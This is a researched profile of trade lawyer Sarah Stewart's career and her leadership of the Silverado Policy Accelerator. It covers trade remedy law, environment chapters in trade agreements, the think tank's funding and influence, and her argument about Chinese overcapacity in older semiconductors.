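# Sarah Stewart's trade policy career and leadership of the Silverado Policy Accelerator

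## Career in trade law, government and business before Silverado

Sarah V. Stewart is an American trade lawyer and former trade negotiator who runs the Silverado Policy Accelerator, a think tank in Washington. She writes and testifies on economic competition between the United States and China, mostly about semiconductors. The debate on chips and artificial intelligence usually focuses on the newest processors, which companies use to train and run AI models and whose sale to China the United States restricts. Stewart works mainly on older chips, which the industry calls foundational, mature or legacy. She defines foundational chips as those made with a process of 28 nanometres or larger. In *Dominance by Design*, her testimony to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, Stewart (2025) argued that nearly every product containing an advanced chip also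 needs foundational chips. She said that if China dominated production of these older chips, it could therefore retaliate whenever Washington tightened its controls on advanced ones.

The remedies Stewart proposes are mostly tariffs, import investigations and export controls. Before 2021, she worked in the parts of law, government and business that deal with them.

### Steel cases at Stewart and Stewart

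Stewart began her career as a trade attorney at the Law Offices of Stewart and Stewart, where she represented American manufacturers and their workers. She worked there for over five years and focused on steel, according to *Sarah Stewart*, her official Silverado Policy Accelerator biography. *Sarah V. Stewart*, a profile from the National Security Institute at George Mason University, gives six years. Neither source gives dates. *Terence P. Stewart*, a U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission biography of the firm's managing partner, suggests that much of the firm's work was in trade remedy cases, in which a domestic industry asks its own government for relief from imports.

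An antidumping duty answers dumping, which means selling goods abroad for less than they fetch at home, or for less than they cost to make. A countervailing duty offsets a foreign government's subsidy. American agencies handle both in much the same way, and a case runs roughly like this:

1. American producers, or a union representing their workers, file a petition with the Department of Commerce and the International Trade Commission, an independent federal agency. The supporters must account for at least a quarter of American output of the product, and for more than half the output of those who take a position.
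2. The Commission decides, normally within 45 days, whether there is a reasonable indication that the imports are injuring the industry or threaten to. If it finds none, the case ends.
3. Commerce sends questionnaires to the foreign producers and calculates how far they dump, or how large their subsidies are. Once it reaches a preliminary finding against them, importers must put down cash deposits.
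4. Commerce settles its final figures, and the Commission makes its final decision on injury.
5. If both agencies find for the petitioners, Commerce issues an order and the customs service collects the duty. Commerce can recalculate the rate every year, and every five years the two agencies decide whether the order should continue.

Suppose a Korean mill sells a tonne of pipe for $1,000 at home and $800 in the United States. The dumping margin is the $200 gap divided by the American price, or 25 per cent, and the importer pays duty at that rate. Most disputes are over the home price. Where home prices are unusable, Commerce can calculate a "normal value" from the producer's costs plus a profit. For China, which it treats as a non-market economy, it usually values labour and materials at prices from a comparable market economy.

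Packard (2019), in *Leibowitz on Trade*, describes a dispute of this sort from after Stewart's time at the firm. Commerce set margins of nearly 25 per cent on oil-well pipe from the Korean producer NEXTEEL, citing a "particular market situation" in Korea, a legal term for conditions that make a producer's prices or costs an unreliable guide. The Court of International Trade rejected the finding for lack of substantial evidence.

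A lawyer for the petitioners therefore has to use company data to prove both that foreign producers are dumping or receiving subsidies and that the American industry has been harmed as a result. To assess injury, the Commission looks at the volume of imports, their effect on prices and the state of the industry. Stewart's 2025 testimony, which compares chips with steel, has sections on price suppression and loss of market share that would fit in an injury brief. She would also have known the limits of the remedy. An order covers particular products from particular countries, so it usually doesn't apply to steel that arrives inside a finished machine, and an industry can't win an order until it is injured or close to it.

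Elizabeth Drake, a partner at the firm, also handled Section 301 petitions and China-specific safeguards, according to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *Elizabeth J. Drake*. The China safeguard, Section 421 of the Trade Act of 1974, allowed temporary relief from a surge of Chinese imports without proof of dumping or subsidy. It lapsed in 2013, and Stewart later asked Congress to bring it back.

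### Trade law for an animal charity

Silverado's biography describes her next employer only as "a major international non-profit organization". The Washington International Trade Association (WITA) profile *Sarah Stewart* identifies it as the Humane Society of the United States, now Humane World for Animals, together with Humane Society International. The National Security Institute names the same two organizations. Stewart held legal and policy posts there and led the creation of what both profiles call a first-ever international legal group. The sources again give no dates.

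Trade agreements can govern commerce in timber, fish and wildlife, so an animal charity has use for a trade lawyer. In February 2012 Humane Society International and another charity, IFAW, wrote to Australia's trade minister about Japan's possible entry into the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a Pacific trade agreement then under negotiation. Their letter, *Participation of Japan in the Trans-Pacific Partnership Trade Negotiations* (2012), stressed the environment and animal protection. Humane Society International also advised American negotiators as a member of an official advisory committee on trade and the environment, according to the *HSUS/HSI Statement on the Trans-Pacific Partnership* (2015), which it issued with the Humane Society of the United States. Stewart's profiles mention no particular filing, so her own part in this work is unclear, but her employer was lobbying over the same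 kind of chapter that she later negotiated.

### Environment chapters at USTR

Stewart worked from 2013 to 2018 at the Office of the United States Trade Representative (USTR), which negotiates American trade agreements. USTR listed her as Director for Environment and Natural Resources when she travelled to Lima in April 2013 and to Panama in January 2014. She was later promoted to Deputy Assistant USTR for Environment and Natural Resources, her last post there, but her biographies do not date the promotion. 21st Century China Center's *Sarah Stewart* wrongly implies that she held the higher rank for all five years.

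The environment chapter of a trade agreement is meant to prevent countries from attracting factories by relaxing or failing to enforce their environmental laws. The Congressional Research Service's *Environmental Provisions in Free Trade Agreements (FTAs)* (2023) sets out the usual duties. Each government must enforce its environmental laws effectively where a failure would affect trade or investment, though it keeps reasonable discretion over enforcement. It must not waive or weaken those laws to attract business, and it must adhere to certain environmental treaties. The chapter therefore mostly holds each country to its own laws rather than to a common standard.

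Environmental obligations in U.S. trade agreements became enforceable only gradually. The North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) of 1994 dealt with the environment in a side agreement. Under the negotiating law that Congress passed in 2002, agreements had one enforceable environmental duty, with penalties capped at $15 million. In 2015 Congress told negotiators to put every environmental obligation under the same dispute procedure as the rest of the agreement, though according to the Sierra Club (2013), an American environmental group, recent agreements already worked that way. The Congressional Research Service notes that the 2015 law also barred negotiators from agreeing to obligations on climate change.

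Stewart's routine work included two trips, to Peru and Panama. In Lima, she and Peruvian officials reviewed Peru's progress on the agreement's forestry annex, including a prototype system for tracking wood from the forest onwards and export permits for protected timber species. In Panama, she co-chaired the first meeting of a joint environmental council, which planned an independent secretariat to hear complaints from the public about weak enforcement. Both visits ended with a public session.

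USTR has also taken stronger steps under the Peru annex when persuasion failed. In January 2019, after Stewart had left, it requested its first environment consultations under the agreement because Peru had moved its forest inspection agency into a ministry, although the annex required the agency to be independent (USTR, 2019). USTR has also had US customs turn away timber from the Peruvian exporter Oroza because of illegally harvested wood in its supply chain.

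Stewart led the US negotiations on the environment chapters of the US-Mexico-Canada Agreement (USMCA) and a proposed agreement with the European Union. The USMCA resulted from President Trump's 2017 decision to renegotiate NAFTA. That September, USTR opened an environmental review of the renegotiation, and the Federal Register's *Request for Comments Concerning an Environmental Review of the Proposed Renegotiation* (2017) lists Stewart as the official to contact with questions about the substance of the review. In such reviews, the agency collects comments on an agreement's foreseeable environmental effects, good and bad, early enough for negotiators to respond to them.

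The three governments signed the USMCA in November 2018. A year later, bargaining between Congress and the administration led to a protocol that changed some of the environmental provisions, and the agreement took effect on 1 July 2020. Stewart had left by the time of the protocol, so the text in force differs in part from the one she negotiated. She was also not the most senior official involved. The Wilson Center's *Jennifer Prescott* also credits Prescott, who was Assistant USTR for the same field, with leading USMCA negotiations. Stewart most likely ran the environment talks under Prescott's supervision.

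The USMCA's environment chapter prohibits the most harmful fisheries subsidies and commits the three countries to act against trafficking in timber, fish and other wildlife. It also covers air quality and marine litter, for the first time in an American trade agreement, according to USTR's *Strongest, Most Enforceable Environmental Obligations of Any Trade Agreement*. In the Canadian edition of the text, Global Affairs Canada's *Canada-United States-Mexico Agreement (CUSMA)*, a law counts as environmental only if its primary purpose is to protect the environment or prevent a danger to human life or health, and worker safety rules are excluded. The chapter presumes that an environmental failure affects trade or investment unless the accused government can show otherwise. Without that presumption, the complaining government would have to prove the link, which is hard when the failure is, for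 example, a badly patrolled forest.

A government with a complaint starts with consultations. If these fail, the dispute goes to senior officials and ministers, and then to the agreement's general dispute procedure, according to the Embassy of Mexico's summary. A panel can then rule on the case, and if the loser does not comply, the winning government may suspend trade benefits. Members of the public have a weaker option. They can file a submission with the secretariat of the Commission for Environmental Cooperation, a body of the three countries. The secretariat may recommend a factual record, which sets out what happened but carries no penalty.

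The first consultations under the chapter concerned Mexico's protection of the vaquita, a critically endangered porpoise, and illegal fishing for totoaba. A year after requesting the consultations, American officials were still working on an action plan with Mexico, according to WTTL's *US Looks to Mexico on Environment Case*.

Outside assessments of the chapter are lukewarm. In *Making the Environment a Priority in North America*, Stevens and Sanchez Ramirez (2021) found that it made a small positive contribution and included a handful of innovations, but largely repeated existing agreements such as the Trans-Pacific Partnership. They also faulted it for leaving out climate change. Amanda Maxwell of the Natural Resources Defense Council made the same criticism in E&E News' *Biden team breaks with greens over trade pact*, though she credited the new protections for conservation. Congress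 is at least partly responsible for the climate omission, given the 2015 law. Enforcement is a fairer target for criticism. Members of the U.S. Senate (2026) wrote in March that the chapter needed fixing and asked for a rapid response mechanism.

At a joint review on 1 July 2026, the United States refused to renew the USMCA in its current form (WTAQ, *Ambassador Greer Issues Statement on the USMCA Joint Review*, 2026). The agreement remains in force and will expire in 2036 unless the three countries agree to extend it (Cunningham, *U.S. says it won't extend key trade deal with Canada and Mexico*, 2026).

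Stewart's biographies call her the lead environment negotiator for the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP) with the EU. USTR's undated *List of Lead Negotiators for the Transatlantic Trade and Investment Partnership (TTIP)* gives David Oliver that role, so she probably led for only part of the talks. The two sides disagreed about how to enforce environmental promises. American practice was to back them with trade sanctions, while the EU relied on consultations and panels of experts. The campaign group Transport & Environment (2015) saw more commitment in the American approach, because it made the few environmental promises enforceable, but judged neither approach adequate. The talks stopped without an agreement, and IEEP, a European environmental policy institute that led a study of TTIP's likely effects, found it hard to say whether they would ever resume.

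### Amazon and the national security tools

Stewart then led Amazon's public policy work on US trade and export controls. Her biographies don't date the job but place it immediately before Silverado, which puts it between 2018 and early 2021. Amazon's *Head, Trade & Economic Security Public Policy, AWS Public Policy, Americas*, a vacancy notice for a later post in the company's cloud business, gives some idea of such work. It describes advocacy in Washington on trade and economic security, including export controls. These policies affect Amazon because tariffs raise the cost of imported goods sold in its online store, and export controls can limit what its cloud business sells abroad.

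An export control bans the sale of listed goods or technology abroad or requires a government licence. The Commerce Department keeps the main American list for products with both civilian and military uses. An exporter looks up the product, then checks the destination, buyer and intended use to see whether it can ship freely, must apply for a licence or should expect a refusal. The immediate cost falls on the American seller, who loses a customer, whereas a tariff falls first on the importer.

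Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 lets the president restrict imports on national security grounds, without proof of dumping or subsidies. The Commerce Department has up to 270 days to investigate, and the president then has 90 days to decide. In 2018 President Trump used it to impose tariffs of 25 per cent on steel and 10 per cent on aluminium. The steel tariffs gave steelmakers broad protection from imports, which Stewart's former clients had sought product by product.

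Under Section 301 of the Trade Act of 1974, USTR investigates whether a foreign government's policy or practice is unfair and burdens American commerce. It asks that government for consultations and takes public comments. If it finds against the government, it can impose tariffs, as it did on a wide range of Chinese goods from 2018 after an investigation into technology transfer and intellectual property. A company or any other interested party can petition for an investigation, but USTR decides whether to open one. Once a case is open, a company such as Amazon can file comments and argue for exclusions from the tariffs.

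Sarah Stewart had joined Silverado as executive director by the time it launched on 24 February 2021. Her former firm's managing partner, Terence P. Stewart (2021), announced this the same day in *Launch of the Silverado Policy Accelerator*.

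## Silverado and Stewart's role in running it

Dmitri Alperovitch and Maureen Hinman founded Silverado. Alperovitch had co-founded the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike in 2011 and left his job as its chief technology officer in 2020. Hinman came directly from USTR, where she was Director for Environment and Natural Resources and led negotiations on environmental goods and services, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Maureen Hinman*. Stewart had held the same job title before her promotion.

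Others at Silverado also came from the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative (USTR). Jennifer Prescott, the Assistant USTR who also worked on the USMCA, was on Silverado's board by 2022. Lauren Stowe, like Stewart a former Deputy Assistant USTR for the environment, joined as general counsel and senior climate policy adviser, according to Silverado's announcement at the time. She stayed until January 2024.

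Stewart was probably involved in Silverado before its public launch. Siviq's *Silverado Policy Accelerator Action Fund* reproduces the first tax return of a sister organisation, covering 18 May to 31 December 2020. The return lists Alperovitch as president and Stewart as a director, treasurer and secretary working two hours a week. The fund received $100 and spent nothing. In *Written Testimony of Dmitri Alperovitch*, Alperovitch (2021) introduced himself to a House committee as Silverado's founder on 10 February, two weeks before the launch.

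Former CIA director General David Petraeus and former Australian prime minister Malcolm Turnbull were honorary chairs of the new organisation's Strategic Council. Terence Stewart, who announced the launch on his blog, was one of its thirty advisers.

### The accelerator model

At its launch, Silverado described an accelerator with three stages, "Cultivating, Incubating, and Accelerating", that would turn new ideas into policy. A few weeks later, in The Record's interview *CrowdStrike co-founder Dmitri Alperovitch on his new policy accelerator*, Alperovitch called the method "a venture capital approach for policy ideas". Silverado would look for good ideas, including other people's, and settle the questions that their authors tend to leave open: which part of government should act, under what authority, by law or by executive order, and who would try to stop it. It would take the result to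 Congress or the administration once either was ready to act.

Alperovitch complained that hardly anyone reads the reports of ordinary think tanks. He blamed this partly on how they are set up. He said many avoid working on legislative language, some because they fear for their nonprofit status and others because of who funds them. He also thought they paid too little attention to timing. An idea has to fall within the Overton window, the range of policies that politicians will consider at a given time, and once the window opens a bill may pass within weeks.

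He gave two examples from cybersecurity. One was a federal board to investigate cyberattacks, modelled on the one that investigates plane crashes. He saw some merit in it but thought policymakers in Washington didn't want a new agency, so Silverado wouldn't work on it. The other was a national requirement to report breaches. This wasn't a high priority for him, but he thought it was worth working on because both parties wanted a law after the SolarWinds hack, in which intruders reached many organisations through one software supplier.

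The comparison with venture capital is loose, because Silverado mostly contributes its staff's time rather than money. It gave about $153,000 in grants in 2024, according to Siviq, a website that reproduces nonprofit tax returns, and two-thirds of that went to the Aspen Institute to support a forum.

The fear of losing nonprofit status also seems exaggerated, at least for Silverado. American charities may spend money on lobbying up to a limit, and comments to an agency in a trade case don't count towards it. Silverado reported spending $4,909 on lobbying in 2024, when its limit was $284,543. Much of its policy work must therefore fall outside the legal definition of lobbying, as Stewart's filings with USTR do.

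### Has Silverado changed a policy?

Silverado's own accounts of its results mostly describe its activities. In a letter on its first anniversary, Silverado Policy Accelerator (2022) listed its new Strategic Council, a Russia-Ukraine exercise with NBC News and partnerships with other institutes. It also claimed credit for "accelerating policy outcomes" but named no law or rule. A year later, Silverado's staff wrote in *Celebrating Silverado's Second Anniversary* (2023) that they had helped strengthen American competitiveness in semiconductors, but did not say how.

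Breach reporting is a useful test of Silverado's influence because Alperovitch named the issue in advance. In March 2022, Congress passed a law that requires operators of critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. But he had picked the issue because senators were already pushing for it. A group that works only on proposals that already have support will often see them pass, whether or not its work makes a difference. Stronger evidence would be a provision that its drafters trace to Silverado, or a bill that changed after Silverado intervened.

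The evidence that Silverado influenced chip policy has the same weakness. Silverado published *Foundational Fabs*, its report on China's older-generation chips, in October 2023, and USTR opened a Section 301 investigation into that industry in December 2024. The timing is consistent with influence but doesn't prove it. Senator Tom Cotton introduced the Chip Security Act, a bill to make exporters verify where AI chips end up, on 9 May 2025, according to AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* (2025). The technical proposal for location checks that Alperovitch cites as his own dates from that July, so it could have helped with implementation but couldn't have prompted the bill.

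There is better evidence that Silverado has access to policymakers. Silverado's *U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission 2025 Report* (2025) congratulated the commission on its annual report and recalled Silverado's own testimony on component tariffs, which are tariffs on the foreign chips inside finished products. The commission, however, can only advise Congress. On 30 April 2026, Stewart interviewed the US Trade Representative, Jamieson Greer, on stage at Silverado's annual summit, and he used the occasion to defend the president's tariffs, according to USTR's *Ambassador Greer at the Silverado Policy Accelerator Summit* (2026). Officials and legislators evidently listen to Silverado, but it is unproven whether they have done anything differently as a result.

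### From climate to geopolitics

Silverado began with three areas of work: cybersecurity, trade and industrial security, and "Eco²Sec", its name for the overlap between economic and ecological security. In its first anniversary letter, Silverado kept all three and promised work on a "Net-Zero Trade Policy". By February 2023, a year after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, it had added great power competition and put it first.

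Silverado now calls itself a "geopolitical think tank", a phrase that appears with its notice of Stewart's June 2025 testimony, *Silverado Provides Oral Testimony on Foundational Semiconductors* (2025). It lists its current areas as national security, trade and industrial security, energy and resource security, and cybersecurity and AI. The ecological area has changed most. In 2021 Silverado wrote of economic and ecological risk and of a "climate imperative", while the equivalent line today concerns energy, resources and "resiliency goals". Stewart's official biography changed similarly, with "energy and environment" among her areas in a 2025 version replaced by "energy security" in a 2026 version.

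Alperovitch's rule about timing may explain some of this, since climate proposals had little chance in Washington after January 2025. Silverado hasn't dropped its environmental work, though. In May 2026 John Corrigan, a Silverado vice president, told a USTR hearing that the United States could use a border pollution measure to respond to factory pollution in the countries it imports from, according to Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Acts, Policies, and Practices of Certain Economies Relating to Structural Excess Capacity* (2026). The hearing was about excess manufacturing capacity, so he was proposing the measure as a remedy for unfair trade.

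The description of the accelerator has also become more conventional. It now lists three steps that most think tanks would say they take (research, new policy thinking and building consensus), followed by a fourth, implementation.

### Stewart's job, the staff and the money

Stewart started as executive director of Silverado Policy Accelerator and later became chief executive as well. Silverado lists her only as executive director in its entry for an October 2022 podcast, but gives both titles in its notice for *Webinar* (2023), held on 26 October 2023. She probably took the second title between those dates. Silverado's 2022 tax return also gives both titles, but it was filed in November 2023, so it doesn't establish when the change happened.

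Her biography says her job is to carry out Silverado's mission in geopolitics, national security, trade, critical supply chains and energy security. The tax returns suggest that she runs the organisation day to day. In 2022 Stewart worked 40 hours a week and was also treasurer and secretary, according to Intellispect, another site that publishes such returns. Alperovitch and Hinman each worked 15 hours, unpaid. By 2024 the chief operating officer, Debra Delay, had taken over as treasurer, and Stewart earned $225,000. Stewart was also one of four voting board members, alongside the two founders and Prescott.

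The senior staff mostly work on trade and supply chains. Silverado Policy Accelerator's *Silverado Organization* lists these posts among others:

- Andrew David, senior vice president for research and analysis
- John Corrigan, vice president of policy for trade and industrial strategy
- Mahnaz Khan, vice president of policy for critical supply chains
- Andy Knipe, director of minerals and metals research
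- Mitch Semanik, director of aerospace and transportation research

Cybersecurity and AI is one of Silverado's four official areas, but the only person on the staff list with cybersecurity in her title is an adviser who is also chief operating officer of a private firm. Alperovitch supplies most of the expertise in this area.

Silverado grew from 10 employees in 2022 to 11 in 2024, while its revenue rose from $1.39 million to $3.12 million. Nearly all of the 2024 revenue came from contributions, with another $56,175 from policy consulting and $42,500 from publications. It spent $2.69 million that year, including about $1.14 million on events and $850,000 on research and writing. That balance fits its original aim of doing more than publishing reports, though events are no more certain than reports to change policy.

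Silverado's donors are mostly unknown, because American charities may withhold donors' names from the public copy of a tax return. Cause IQ's *Silverado Policy Accelerator* lists one funder, the American Endowment Foundation, with an undated grant of $1,380,000. Silverado reported the same amount in total contributions for 2022, so the foundation was probably its only funder that year. But the foundation manages donor-advised funds, in which people give it money and recommend where it should go, and a recipient's accounts can list the foundation instead of the original donor. Alperovitch told The Record that Silverado had no commercial stake in its work and that funders constrained other think tanks. Outsiders can't check whether Silverado has a commercial stake without knowing who funds it, which matters because it recommends tariffs and export controls that affect particular companies.

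In May 2026, USTR still referred to Stewart as Silverado's chief executive and executive director, and Silverado continues to list her as chief executive. According to her Silverado biography, she is a fellow of the National Security Institute and sits on the boards of GirlSecurity and the Washington International Trade Foundation. Silverado has also given the foundation money, including $15,000 in 2024 to sponsor events. According to her WITA profile, she is also secretary of WITA's board, advises the Center for Climate and Trade and serves on an advisory board for American University's environmental law programme.

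### Who speaks on what

Stewart handles most of Silverado's work before trade agencies. She testified at a USTR hearing on supply chains in May 2024 and again in March 2025 in the Section 301 case on Chinese chips. She also explains trade law to the press. When the Supreme Court struck down President Trump's emergency tariffs in February 2026, she discussed the ruling on a Forbes programme (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *Sarah Stewart, Silverado CEO, Joins "Forbes Newsroom" on SCOTUS Ruling*, 2026). At the 2025 summit in California, she hosted a "trade masterclass" with other trade lawyers and negotiators (Silverado Policy Accelerator, *Silverado's Third Annual Summit, American Mandate*, 2025).

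Alperovitch speaks more on strategy, war and AI. He hosts Silverado's podcast, *Geopolitics Decanted*, and published the book *World on the Brink* in April 2024. According to FPRI, a foreign policy institute, the book sets out a grand strategy for winning what he calls Cold War II, the contest with China. Silverado lists the book among its own reports on semiconductors.

His fullest recent statement on AI chips is his testimony of 16 April 2026 to the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party. In *Written Statement of Dmitri Alperovitch*, Alperovitch (2026) argued that computing power, rather than talent, data or money, limits each country's progress in AI. He quoted the founder of the Chinese AI company DeepSeek as saying that the company's problem was the embargo on high-end chips. He also expected AI systems to begin speeding up their own improvement, which would give the first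 country to reach that point a lead that others might never close. He therefore considered any advanced chip sold to China a strategic loss and asked for "no licenses". He compared such sales to selling rockets to the Soviet Union during the space race.

He would also ban sales of any electronics to Chinese companies that the Pentagon has designated as military, such as Tencent. The Pentagon's list doesn't itself restrict exports, so the ban would need a new rule. To catch smugglers, he backed location checks on chips and heavier use of civil penalties, which require less proof than a criminal case. He would require cloud companies to identify their customers, so that Chinese firms couldn't train models on chips abroad.

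Chipmaking equipment is a harder problem for his case. China's imports of it rose from $10.7 billion in 2016 to $51.1 billion in 2025, while the American share fell from 23 to 9 per cent. Those figures imply that American sales grew from about $2.5 billion to $4.6 billion, but other countries' sales grew far faster. Alperovitch concluded that American controls can't work alone. He wanted Washington to press its allies to match them and, if necessary, to use the foreign direct product rule, which extends American controls to goods made abroad with American technology. He also wanted tighter limits on deep ultraviolet lithography machines, an older technology for printing circuits, because Huawei had used them to produce fairly advanced 7-nanometre chips.

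Another witness, Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, was more guarded. He said export controls had "bought us some time" but were not a complete solution, and that China was racing to build its own industry across the whole supply chain, according to an account of the hearing by the Coalition for a Prosperous America, which represents domestic producers.

Alperovitch and Stewart don't divide their subjects strictly. They appeared together on the October 2022 podcast about the Biden administration's new export controls on chips, and his 2026 testimony ended on her subject. He told the committee that an iPhone has three advanced chips and 150 foundational ones. He repeated the warning about Chinese retaliation that Stewart had given the U.S.-China commission ten months earlier and, like her, asked for component tariffs.

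## Her argument about China and older-generation chips

Stewart argues that almost every electronic product needs older-generation chips and that the Chinese state is paying for a rapid expansion in making them. In her account, the surplus pushes down prices and drives out American producers, and the resulting dependence on China would let Beijing resist American controls on AI chips. She makes this argument most fully in her June 2025 testimony to the U.S.-China commission. Much of the testimony's evidence comes from *Foundational Fabs*, an October 2023 Silverado Policy Accelerator report that she wrote with four co-authors.

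### Why older chips matter

The size in a process's name, such as 28 nanometres, is a rough label for how finely a factory prints circuits. Smaller sizes fit more transistors on a chip, which matters for the processors in phones and AI data centres. Older processes are good enough for chips that regulate power, read sensors or adjust a car seat. *China's Mature Semiconductor Overcapacity* (Schumacher, 2024) puts the boundary for older processes at 22 nanometres rather than Stewart's 28. Analysts usually leave memory chips out of the older category because manufacturers make most of them on newer processes, according to technology policy consultant Paul Triolo in *Legacy Chip Overcapacity in China*, a 2024 commentary for the Washington think tank CSIS.

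Stewart said that foundational chips would account for 76 per cent of the world's foundry capacity in 2024. A foundry is a factory that makes chips to other companies' designs. The figure measures how many of these chips factories can produce, not their value. The average car contained over 1,700 chips in a 2024 survey by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), according to its *Public Report on the Use of Mature-Node Semiconductors*.

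AI hardware also needs older chips. Every high-performance processor works alongside power-management chips, microcontrollers and sensors, according to *多家晶圆代工厂，酝酿涨价* (2026), a report from the Chinese financial news service 财联社.

American export controls cover equipment for advanced chips, but China can import most of what it needs to make older ones. Stewart compared this to denying China carbon fibre while letting it corner the world's aluminium. Her critics mostly accept that older chips are important but disagree with her about what China's expansion will do.

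### State money and new factories

China invests in chips mainly through the "Big Fund", a series of state funds that buy shares in semiconductor companies. Its first two phases invested over $50 billion, by Stewart's account, and a third has $47 billion. Provincial funds add about $45 billion, and firms also get cheap land and tax breaks. State bodies are major owners of the two largest foundries, SMIC and Hua Hong. They also own more than 80 per cent of the memory maker CXMT and more than 90 per cent of its rival YMTC. Stewart concluded that American companies are in effect competing with a government.

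USTR reached much the same view in December 2025, at the end of the Section 301 case in which Stewart had testified. In its *Notice of Action* (2025), USTR counted over 100 Chinese industrial plans for semiconductors in 25 years. China's last published sales targets were 56 per cent of the international market and 80 per cent of its own.

Triolo was less sure that the money gives Chinese firms an edge. He found that SMIC's and Hua Hong's profit margins, investment and depreciation were close to industry averages, so it was hard to blame their price cuts on subsidies. But a state shareholder that accepts low returns would help a company without necessarily raising its margins. Schumacher lists Chinese investors' lower profit expectations as one possible reason for low prices.

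The United States also subsidizes its chip industry. At USTR's hearing in March 2025, Cao Wenjia of a Chinese trade chamber pointed to the $52.7 billion in the CHIPS and Science Act (USTR, *PRC Semiconductors 301 Investigation Hearing Transcript*, 2025). The Chinese equity funds that Stewart lists total almost three times that amount.

Silverado tracks the expansion through China's imports of chipmaking equipment, which were worth $49.2 billion in 2024. Taiwan, the next largest importer, bought $21.1 billion. China's total rose 4 per cent in 2025, according to Silverado's *China's Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment (SME) Imports Hit Record Levels in 2025* (2026). The figures are good evidence that China is building factories, but weaker evidence of which chips those factories will make or who will own them, because they cover equipment for every kind of chip and foreign companies including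 Samsung, TSMC and Texas Instruments have plants in China.

USTR expected China to have about half of the world's capacity for foundational logic chips by 2029, according to Thompson Hine's *USTR Initiates Section 301 Investigation on China's Targeting of the Semiconductor Industry* (2024). Silverado Policy Accelerator cites a Bloomberg estimate that China will have more than 40 per cent of capacity for all foundational chips by the early 2030s.

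### Is there a glut?

Stewart uses the US Treasury's definition of overcapacity, which is production capacity "untethered from global demand". Her main figure is that by 2027 the supply of 22 and 28 nanometre chips will exceed demand by 230 per cent. Taken literally, this means the world could make 3.3 of these chips for each one in demand, and the average factory would be about 70 per cent idle.

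The title of her chart, "Worldwide Increase in Foundry Capacity and Demand", suggests a different reading, in which the growth in capacity exceeds the growth in demand by 230 per cent. Suppose capacity and demand both start at 100. If demand grows by 10 and capacity by 33, the increase in capacity is 230 per cent larger than the increase in demand, but total capacity exceeds total demand by only 21 per cent, a far smaller surplus than her sentence describes. The chart covers the whole world, so it doesn't isolate China's contribution. Stewart attributes the chart only to "industry data" and says more extensive data is hard to obtain.

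A surplus of that size might not be unusual. Triolo reported that some in the industry consider 15 to 20 per cent excess production ideal, because fires, storms and equipment failures regularly take factories out of use. He also objected to adding up capacity by process size. A line that makes power chips for cars can't quickly switch to display chips, so there can be a shortage of one and a surplus of the other at the same process size. And foundries, which will account for most of China's expansion, make chips to customers' orders.

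Ebrahimi's other main objection is that China is making these chips for its own market. China sold solar panels abroad from the start, whereas its chipmakers are replacing imports. In *Chinese Mature Node Overcapacity*, a 2024 paper for the French institute Ifri, he found that Chinese customers' share of the chipmaker SMIC's revenue rose from 47 per cent in 2017 to over 80 per cent in 2023. He described China as "decoupling from, not flooding" the world market.

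This is the best case against Stewart's comparison with steel, but it has two weaknesses. First, chips sold to factories in China don't necessarily go to Chinese consumers. Schumacher quotes the head of a European chipmaker saying that about half of the products it ships to China go on to Western buyers after processing. Second, import replacement still hurts the companies that lose the sales. Ebrahimi himself expected Western producers to redirect chips from China to their home markets, which would lower prices there. American producers can therefore suffer even if no Chinese chip reaches the United States.

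In 2024, analysts disagreed about whether China had overcapacity in older chips. Rhodium Group's *Thin Ice* judged the data on factory use "inconclusive" for anyone seeking a "smoking gun" of overcapacity. Hutcheson was more alarmed in an undated newsletter, *The Chip Insider®– China's IC Market Flooding*, writing that factories for older chips were running well below 80 per cent of capacity worldwide and that a glut had caused prices in China to collapse. Schumacher estimated that fully assessing Chinese demand would require detailed analysis of about 80 different uses for chips.

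The market has since tightened. SMIC used 93.7 per cent of its capacity in the second quarter of 2026, up from a low of around 80 per cent in 2024, and Hua Hong ran above its rated capacity, according to *芯片涨价函满天飞，晶圆厂先成大赢家？* (2026), an article on the Chinese business site 虎嗅网. In *晶圆代工业，集体涨涨涨*, 丰 (2026) reported that several foundries for older chips raised prices by 10 to 45 per cent during the year. 丰 also reported that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that dominates the foundry business, plans to raise prices by up to 10 per cent in 2027 on older processes, including 28 nanometres.

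Prices are rising in large part because AI servers need more power chips, while TSMC and Samsung have cut some of their older capacity. The research firm TrendForce expects the increases to continue into 2027, according to 财联社.

Stewart's forecast for 2027 now looks wrong, at least in its timing. A glut could still come later. SMIC's capital spending rose 17.5 per cent in the second quarter, and 虎嗅网 warned of another price war if demand doesn't keep up with the new factories. But the shortage may strengthen her argument about dependence. Taiwanese foundries are giving up some older processes, and part of their business is going to mainland China. Hsiao (2026), in *China's foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, concluded that Chinese foundries had shown they could fill their factories, raise prices and make money on older chips, largely by selling to Chinese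 customers. If so, they may be able to keep their market share without the price cuts Stewart described.

### How much cheaper are Chinese chips?

Stewart conceded that comprehensive price data isn't public and that her evidence is largely anecdotal. Her examples cover very different goods:

| Product | Chinese price compared with others |
|---|---|
| Silicon carbide wafers | As low as $500, against $1,500 for an American firm's two years earlier |
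| Foundry wafers | Lower for 72 per cent of comparable wafers, with a median gap of 10 per cent |
| Chips from some Chinese suppliers, 2022 and 2023 | 20 to more than 30 per cent lower |
| Microcontrollers from one company, May 2024 | A quarter of its competitor's price |
| CXMT's memory chips | 20 to 30 per cent lower, by one estimate |

The silicon carbide example is the most dramatic but the least representative. The prices are for blank wafers rather than finished chips. Manufacturers use these wafers to make power chips for products such as electric cars. The example also compares an old price from Wolfspeed, the American market leader, with the lowest recent Chinese offer. Wolfspeed did face real competition, however. Its market share fell from 53 per cent in 2022 to 34 per cent in 2024, when two Chinese firms had 17 per cent each.

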